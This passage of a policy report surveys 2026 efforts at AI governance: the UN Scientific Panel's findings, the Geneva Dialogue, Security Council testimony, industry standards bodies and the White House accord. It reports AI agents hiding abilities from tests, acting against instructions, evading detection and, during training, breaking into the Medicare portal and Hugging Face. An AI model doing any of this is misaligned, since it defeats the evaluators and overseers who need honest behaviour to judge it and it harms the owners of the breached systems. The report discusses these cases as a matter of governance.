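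Those understandings will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the review is when states could give them "more teeth". He doubts much will change before then, although any state can introduce a resolution earlier.

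Both bodies are also less useful because they may deal only with non-military AI and because the Secretariat must support them from existing resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make publicly.

### What the Scientific Panel found

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

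The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. This is partly because ordinary tests no longer work well. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, and a model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training. The Panel is more worried by what it calls evaluation awareness. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that can also deceive could hide a dangerous ability until the test is over. Agents are even harder to test because their tasks are long and several agents may affect each other in ways that testing one alone would not reveal.

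Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act, but if they act earlier, they will be partly guessing. The Panel doesn't tell them which to choose, but it says that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

A second group of findings shows that AI development is concentrated in private companies and in two countries. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and about when to release a model.

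The Panel's most distinctive evidence is about languages. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and safeguards built around American habits may not catch problems such as a scam that uses an East African mobile payment service. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer that tests mainly in English would miss such failures, and a coalition of rich countries might too. The best-supported argument for a common evidence base is that it reveals dangers that richer institutions overlook.

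The Panel states some findings more firmly than others. It says bluntly that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also says that models are lowering the expertise terrorists need to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The report as a whole represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point.

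Guterres and his envoy, Gill, sound more certain. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) takes its headline from Guterres's words, and Gill called the findings "independently verified" in the press release. That overstates what a body without a laboratory can do. For example, the Panel relies partly on Anthropic's own publications for what Anthropic's Mythos model can do. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, more modestly called the report a common baseline that any government can use, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

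The report also gives the UN itself only limited support. The Panel assumes, without testing it, that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks. It describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists, alongside existing venues such as ISO, the safety institutes' network and the Frontier Model Forum, which it criticizes as partial and ad hoc. In a passage on open-source AI it goes further, saying that bodies like the UN can play "a critical role in coordinating global standards", but it doesn't compare them with other candidates. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about how well any of them work. The report makes a strong case that somebody other than developers should assess frontier models, but it leaves open whether UN norms would work better than anyone else's.

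### Geneva: the Dialogue and the ITU's commission

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. (*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.) Guterres noted that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

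This audience was concerned with more than frontier safety. According to CADE, recurring themes included infrastructure, human rights, child protection and the gap between countries with and without AI. Safe and secure AI was one of several tracks. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led it with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society.

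*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) says developers should release a new system only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols, and report incidents that happen after deployment. As worded, the reporting rule would not have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, which both happened before deployment.

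The two also propose steps that they think the UN could take immediately. One is a formal channel from the Panel's scientists to the governments in the Dialogue, in time for the meeting in May. Another is a "common reference baseline" for safety. The UN would assemble it from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for developers, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and standards from ISO and the US standards agency NIST. States could then see in one place what others already require and decide what to add at home.

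This seems the most practical of the Geneva proposals, since it needs no new treaty and no access to models. But it would have the same weaknesses as its parts. ISO's management standard doesn't list any dangerous capabilities, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. The proposal would still require agreement on the thresholds that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want developers to meet.

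They also want countries to test rules together in small cross-border trials, as financial regulators do, and a trust fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries. The trust fund would be modeled on the one behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Many people hope the AI Panel will follow the IPCC's path. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and states signed a framework convention on climate change two years later. But that convention set no binding limits on emissions, so the precedent is better evidence that shared science can start negotiations than that those negotiations will produce strict rules.

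The ITU launched its AI for Good Global Commission at about the same time as the Dialogue. Stokel-Walker lists members from Amazon, Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, in addition to the Anthropic, Google and Microsoft figures already mentioned. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. Company members bring knowledge that the UN lacks. They also make it harder to claim that UN norms would be free of commercial interests, at least if the commission had a large part in writing them.

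### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security, where the speakers included Bengio and the heads of three companies. According to Xinhua, Bengio told the council that some agents from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked states for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI systems that are safe by design, meaning that safety should come from how developers build a system and not only from restrictions they add afterwards.

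Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new threats. Australia had no such channels when OpenAI's email arrived.

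Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, separated his requests by how much agreement they would need. The first was for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced such weapons under a 1972 convention, so agreeing to the ban would be politically easy. The second was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models themselves and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He also proposed common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

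Verification is the most demanding of these requests, because a state cannot check a developer's claims without access to its models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers three weeks earlier. Amodei may well want a system that binds all developers equally before his company opens its models to more governments. If so, his speech is an argument for a common rule, and it also shows that governments can expect little access without one.

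Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that an AI agent had attacked, wanted global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He suggested that developers should have to share full agent traces, which record each step an agent took. Outsiders could then investigate without relying on the developer's summary, although somebody might also use the trace of a successful attack to repeat it. Delangue also warned against fear and science-fiction imagery. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he favoured open-source tools to spread control.

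All four men wanted some shared way of reporting incidents, and three also wanted common standards for testing models or for monitoring and disclosing incidents. This is considerable agreement among competitors, a victim and an independent scientist. According to Xinhua's account, none of them said that the UN should write the standards. A private standards body could provide much of what Altman asked for, and his company was helping to build one. Two days before the meeting, Oweke complained that technology companies keep asking governments to unite on AI safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it.

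### Guterres's framework and the Bridgetown Call

At Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to begin work on a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and support for countries that lack the means to apply them. It would also include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also said countries should be more open about near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others can learn from them.

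Three days earlier, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms, but he likewise told the summit that he did not assume one model for everyone.

These descriptions are compatible if agreeing on a rule is treated as separate from enforcing it. States would agree at the UN on, say, what counts as a serious incident and which tests a frontier model should undergo. Each government would then write as much of this as it wished into its own law, and its safety institute, or another it trusted, would run the tests. A government without an institute could rely on results from elsewhere because all the institutes would measure the same things. Mottley seems to take a similar view. She told the summit that only governments willing to regulate and legislate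 can rein in the concentration of power.

Oversight is harder to reconcile with a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation. Overseers need access to frontier models, and the framework cannot give anyone the right to enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Only the American or Chinese government, or the company, could grant that right. Without it, independent overseers would have access only for as long as the developer agreed, as Britain's institute does now.

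The one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, during the session in which the Assembly reviews the Compact. States could therefore consider the framework and the future of the Panel and Dialogue together. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

The summit produced no negotiated text, but its hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung describes as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. The Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of the processors that AI runs on. The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building is meant to raise about $3 billion in initial pledges,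 but the Call names no donors. A UN-backed network for capacity-building already has 27 centres in five regions.

Most of this is about capacity, and to a critic it might look like development aid labelled as safety. Supporters reply that the two are hard to separate. A government that cannot test a model in its own languages doesn't know what its people are exposed to, and has little to contribute when others negotiate the thresholds. In a thematic brief released the day before the summit, the Panel recommended such local tests because they show where a model falls short or is unsafe. On this view, a vote for every country is worth much less without the means to use it, so the missing $3 billion is a problem for the argument from legitimacy as well as for the budget.

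### Only what nobody else can do

Friederike Schüür, a senior policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London who attended the Geneva Dialogue, defends a smaller role for the UN. She told Stokel-Walker that countries should govern the aspects of AI they can handle nationally, and that the same goes for regional bodies and even for effective self-regulation by the industry. In her view, the UN should take on the problems that cross all of these boundaries, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

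In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no standard for deciding whether to report and did not have the right address. A UN service could maintain an agreed definition of an incident, a common reporting form, and a list of one office in each country that answers at any hour. It could also pass warnings to other states whose systems the same agent might have entered. The UN could do this without understanding a frontier model better than its developer does, and without judging whether anyone should release it.

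There are precedents in public health and nuclear safety. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, every participating state must keep a contact point available at all times and notify the organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. It obliges a country to warn others that radiation from an accident may reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. States that disagreed about most other nuclear policy could accept this because any of them might be exposed to radiation from the next accident.

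Both systems place the duty on governments, which can usually find out about an outbreak or a reactor fire on their own territory. An AI incident may be visible only in a company's logs, so the service would also need national laws that make developers look for incidents and report them.

Other organizations could also collect incident reports. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain public records of AI incidents, as the Panel's report mentions, and developers could send confidential reports to one another through a body of their own. The UN's advantage is in delivering warnings, because it already deals with every government that might need one, including those that belong to no AI coalition and have nothing to offer a developer in return.

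## The case for the developers setting their own standards

Supporters of industry standards argue that developers may be best placed to write the rules because they already have the evidence, the models and the engineers. Even a UN warning service would have to rely on developers to find incidents in their own logs.

### Expertise, speed and a shared reputation

Writing a good test for a frontier model requires knowing roughly what the model can do, and most of the people who know that work for its developer. Testing and investigating also take a lot of money and computing power. OpenAI spends as much in about six weeks on searching its records for misbehaving agents as Australia gave its AI safety institute in total, which was A$30 million.

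Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for frontier safety. In June he told a US House subcommittee that the hacking abilities of this year's models should not have surprised anybody (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He recalled that in early 2025 researchers forecast that the best score on a hard software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so. Three leading models then scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Few policymakers had followed the trend, so he asked Congress to strengthen the channels through which the industry already briefs the government, which he thought would be faster than building new institutions.

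His example only partly supports his case, because the forecast concerned a public test, which outsiders can follow without access to private records. Outsiders depend on developers for information that no public test measures, such as what an agent did during training.

Companies can also act quickly. ISO needs about three years to produce one standard, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to open a self-regulatory organization by early 2027, less than a year after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the idea behind it in July 2026. But companies can be slow when their lawyers have to agree. The Frontier Model Forum's members launched it in July 2023 with a mandate to share information about risks, and signed an agreement to do so 20 months later. Experts and counsel spent about a year defining what the companies could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind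 Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Developers can also protect people in every country at once by adding a safeguard to a model or stopping a training run, without waiting for any parliament to ratify anything. But this would not resolve Mottley's complaint that small states never get to comment on the rules. And a developer can treat countries differently, as Anthropic did when it gave American organizations early access to Mythos 5.1 but not Britain's institute.

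Finally, developers have a selfish reason to set standards, because one company's accident harms all of them. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia promised a reporting law that would also cover Anthropic, which had found no breach of a government system there. American nuclear utilities faced the same problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A careful AI developer likewise has a reason to police a careless rival, and it employs people who would know what to look for.

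The strength of this motive depends on whether the public hears about the accident. It gives a company little reason to disclose a breach that nobody else would have detected, which may have been true of the Medicare breach. A company that releases a model too early also keeps all the revenue but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its competitors, so each company may take more risk than the group would want. An industry body can correct this only if it has some power over its members.

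### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the longest record of any industry body that deals specifically with frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026, according to Meserole. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. The Forum's *Our mission* page describes a non-profit that concentrates on severe dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Membership fees fund it, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees its director. It has the tax status of an American trade association, but its policy is not to lobby.

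The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that meet the criteria on its *Membership* page. A company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It needs a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, and it must support outside evaluations and research. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

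A developer without any safety programme could not meet these criteria. But each member writes its own guidelines, and the criteria set no common threshold for danger. They also don't provide for inspections or fines, or give the Forum power to stop a release. OpenAI could have made the opposite decision about Astra and still met all the criteria.

The Forum's most concrete achievement is the information-sharing agreement of March 2025, which all its members have signed. It covers three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sets out:

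- Flaws in frontier models, such as a jailbreak or a way of corrupting the training data.
- Threats to the models, including who might try to steal or manipulate one and how.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share safety information voluntarily. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. Exchanging jailbreaks privately is useful because one that works on one company's model may work on another's, and publishing it would help attackers. Members have also used their sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that either a researcher or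 an attacker might ask. The update contains no figures on how often or how quickly members share.

The agreement does not clearly cover the Medicare breach, because it deals with threats to frontier models and the agent attacked somebody else's system. OpenAI could have shared what the agent was capable of, since autonomy is on the list, but the information would have gone to its competitors and not to Services Australia, which is not a party. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to open further channels to governments "as needed".

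In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief a regulator about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its internal tests. The two sides would agree on what was useful to share. A government would learn more this way than it does now, but would have no right to ask for anything beyond what they had agreed.

The Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations, and it also publishes guidance. Its *Updates* page lists briefs from early 2025 on how to set danger thresholds and what to disclose about biological safety tests. A longer technical report describes how companies assess dangerous capabilities, though the Forum calls it a snapshot of current practice because the science is changing so fast. Papers like these could become the first drafts of a common standard, but members can ignore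 them.

### Three broader coalitions

The Partnership on AI is older and much broader than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it now has many members from universities, the media and civil society. In 2023 it published guidance on deploying large models safely, with different advice depending on how capable a model is and how widely its developer releases it. Outsiders have more influence in the Partnership than in the Forum, but they cannot make a developer follow the advice.

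The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in 2024, works on the narrower problem of protecting AI systems from attackers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others use it to develop open guidance and tools, such as ways to check where a model and its training data came from. Following this guidance would make a company's model weights harder to steal, but it has little to do with whether the company should build a dangerous model.

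MLCommons began with tests of how fast computers can train and run AI models, and later moved into safety. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, gives a chatbot more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the answers on a five-point scale. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. Of the four bodies, it comes closest to offering a common measure that anyone can use to compare models. But a chatbot's answers are little help in predicting whether an agent will break out of a test environment, and a poor grade does not prevent a company from selling the model.

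### From Hassabis's referee to the Standards Authority

On 14 July, Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who was then running Google's AI work, published a proposal for the United States to create a standards body that would test frontier models before their release. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund and which polices them under government oversight. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, was probably "only a few short years away".

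He expected most of the money to come from the AI industry, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power to run large-scale tests. Industry funding is a reasonable way to secure that expertise, but it would leave the testers dependent on the companies they test.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body before the industry's public debate about slowing down in mid-September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal.

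Most of what is known about their plan since then comes from unnamed sources in The Information's report of 24 September. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would reportedly write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. By 4 December there was no confirmed launch.

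The subjects are well chosen. If the Authority defined a reportable incident, OpenAI would no longer have to work out for itself which standard applied when its agent broke into a foreign agency. Certified auditors could help provide the outside checks that developers' internal records lack.

But the reported plan is weaker than Hassabis's in two respects. His body would run the tests itself, while the Authority might only specify how others should run them. He also based his design on a regulator that answers to the government. Stan reports that the three companies wanted federal oversight at first, but that version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

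The companies have yet to explain what powers the Authority would have over its members. If it had none, a developer that failed a test could release its model anyway or leave the Authority. The companies would also have to decide whether every frontier developer could join and how much say the founders would keep. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the real dispute is over "who writes" the guardrails.

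Hassabis seems to want people other than engineers to help set the standards. He gave up running Google's AI work in August, and now chairs Google DeepMind and spends more time on policy. On 4 December he backed the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, and The National quotes him as saying that some deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". Under those principles, developers and the organizations that deploy their models share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That would be a useful norm, but someone still has to decide which harms are foreseeable and what share of responsibility is proportionate.

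### Amodei's three steps and the embedded evaluators

Three days before OpenAI's confirmation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

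Each step is harder than the one before. A company can invite evaluators in whenever it likes. Coordinating the pace of progress requires rivals to trust one another, and competition law may forbid them to agree on it. Global cooperation would have to include China. The National notes that Amodei also supports stricter export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. Those controls won't make Chinese cooperation easier to get.

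Anthropic acted on its promise within about a month. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that in October Anthropic announced it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, the same sort of access as its own employees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Embedded evaluators could avoid the late access that limits safety institutes. An evaluator with an employee's access might see a model while only the company is using it, and could ask the engineers why an agent had behaved strangely instead of relying on a summary. Such evaluators at OpenAI in June might have spotted the Medicare breach before August, though OpenAI's own security staff did not.

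Six evaluators can read very few of the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched, so they would mostly have to check the company's monitoring methods and samples of its results. Anthropic also chose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, so their independence will depend a lot on what they can publish without its permission.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

The most detailed set of shared promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Nvidia and xAI are not members of the Forum, and two companies that are, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord.

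The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet, quotes the accord's main clauses at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then describes four "layers of controls and audits". The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for these layers. The table combines the original promises with those dates, which come from the Reuters report in The Standard and from Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement directly.

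| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
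| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with an independent body that assesses whether the same controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" for the committee to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

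The companies also promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices", so the accord could feed into the Standards Authority or compete with it.

The clause on technical controls is better than it first looks. It applies during training, which is when the agents entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and it mentions hacking. The four layers also fit together sensibly. An internal team may catch problems the engineers miss, and an outsider checks both groups and can report to directors who don't run the laboratory.

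But the companies have left themselves a lot of discretion. They have to announce by the end of December how and when they will put the technical controls in place, but the controls themselves can come later. They are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor that starts in January may have to use the company's existing rules or bring its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so six auditors could use six methods and produce results that can't be compared.

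None of the four layers obliges a company to publish an audit or to hold back a model that does badly in one. A board committee would have the authority to do either. Its members also owe a duty to shareholders, who might lose money from a delay but might lose more from a disaster.

The signatories did not have to agree about how dangerous AI is. Trump had dismissed warnings about it as "hoaxes", and two weeks before the signing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called such predictions "irresponsible", as The Straits Times reported. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to slow the whole industry down. All three could support asking companies to check their controls in a text that does not mention pace. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

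Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the largest developers. The government added follow-up that a purely private agreement lacks. It called the companies back after two months and publicly announced their deadlines, so anyone can check on 1 January whether each has named an auditor.

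### Companies that also ask for laws

The developers that want to write standards also keep asking for legislation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, six days before the company confirmed its work on a standards body. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both leaders pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. They used these pauses to argue for stricter rules, though they could have presented them as proof that self-regulation works.

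Anthropic had proposed such a law in July 2025, a transparency law covering only the largest developers. Each would have to publish its own framework for managing severe risks and a summary of its tests. The law would protect whistleblowers and make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its framework. Two months later Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill, which took a similar approach.

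Under a law like this, the developer would still choose its own danger thresholds, but the state would punish it for misleading the public about them. This may be the most defensible version of the case for industry standards, because it uses the companies' knowledge without relying entirely on their word. The law would not help much if a developer set its thresholds too high and was honest about them.

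Developers have a commercial reason to want a law. A company that spends months on safety tests loses ground to a rival that skips them, and a law, unlike a voluntary body, can force the rival to take part. A law could also protect companies from competition lawsuits if they agree to delay a dangerous model, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law. The signatories of the White House accord also left open the possibility of a law, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

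A federal law, however, could either add to the duties that California already imposes or replace them, perhaps with weaker ones. Only a law that replaced the state rules would give developers a single set of rules for the whole country. A company that supports "national rules" in general might not accept a law that left California's duties in force.

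## The case for willing states and companies acting together

Even a strict American law would cover only developers under US jurisdiction, and a rule that all 193 UN members must agree on could take years. Some governments would rather agree on norms now with the countries and companies that are ready, and let the rest join later. France, Norway, Finland and Britain have each tried a version of this since September 2026.

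### Why start small

A coalition can supply what the UN and the industry each lack, because governments can turn a norm into law and developers know what their models can do. A small group also doesn't need the consent of those who object. Norway and Canada could agree on a common form for incident reports even if the United States objected, whereas a US veto would block a binding decision of the Security Council.

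Emmanuel Macron expects such a group to grow by putting pressure on those outside it. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes an interview in which he promised to promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. He called this the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. One of his examples was a charter on children that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to commit to. He said companies would accept the principle that somebody should audit and certify a model before children use it.

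Governments have set up international bodies quickly before. A former chief of staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, gave two examples in IPS Journal in October. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The article argues that in both cases they began with what the new body had to do rather than wait for a perfect institutional fit.

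The FATF is probably the best model for a coalition on AI. The G7 group of rich democracies founded it with 16 members, and it published forty recommendations within a year. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, though most had no part in writing the first version. The FATF cannot fine anybody, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks become warier of doing business in a listed country, which can be expensive for that country.

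This worked because the founders included the United States and most of the large financial centres, and few countries could do without access to them. A coalition on frontier AI without the United States and China has no comparable power over developers. But its members are customers, and they could refuse to buy models for their ministries and hospitals from a developer that ignored the coalition's norms. None of the texts such groups issued in 2026 provides for this.

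The same article also describes how a 15% minimum corporate tax agreement, which the OECD brokered in 2021, failed after Donald Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States. A coalition that any member can leave is vulnerable to political change in its largest members.

Members also have to accommodate differences between their legal systems. The OECD's convention against bribery does this through "functional equivalence", which lets countries use different laws as long as the results are comparable. A technical body assesses each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so the country under review can't block it alone. A similar arrangement could suit AI. The EU already imposes binding duties on developers, whereas Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting in November that states could take different approaches to monitoring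 models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

It is less clear whom each country would send. Banking supervisors can work together on the Basel Committee because they have roughly the same job at home. The IPS Journal article points out that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

The United States is willing to build small coalitions of its own. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the declaration is meant to protect the technology, energy and logistics needed to develop advanced AI, and that it sets up working groups. The declaration doesn't deal with model safety. The United States therefore seems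 to object to the subject of the European initiatives rather than to small coalitions in general.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first attempts were summits. Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reports that 28 governments, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on evaluating the risks of AI. Their declaration said that AI "poses significant risks", and Transformer's *Leaked* quotes a passage on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It was notable for rival powers to sign this when many people thought loss of control was science fiction.

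At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a framework that defined the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration. Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without protective measures. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' agreement.

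France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China and India among the signatories of the summit's statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, complained that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while a British spokesperson wanted more "practical clarity on global governance". Olson found little about safety in the 799-word statement. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks in time for Paris, but the French left any follow-up out of the programme, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes.

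India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, drew the widest support. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam also made two promises there, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish anonymized statistics on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills, and improve how they test models in more languages and local settings. The testing promise addresses the language gap that the Scientific Panel later described. Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities or a developer's decision to release a model.

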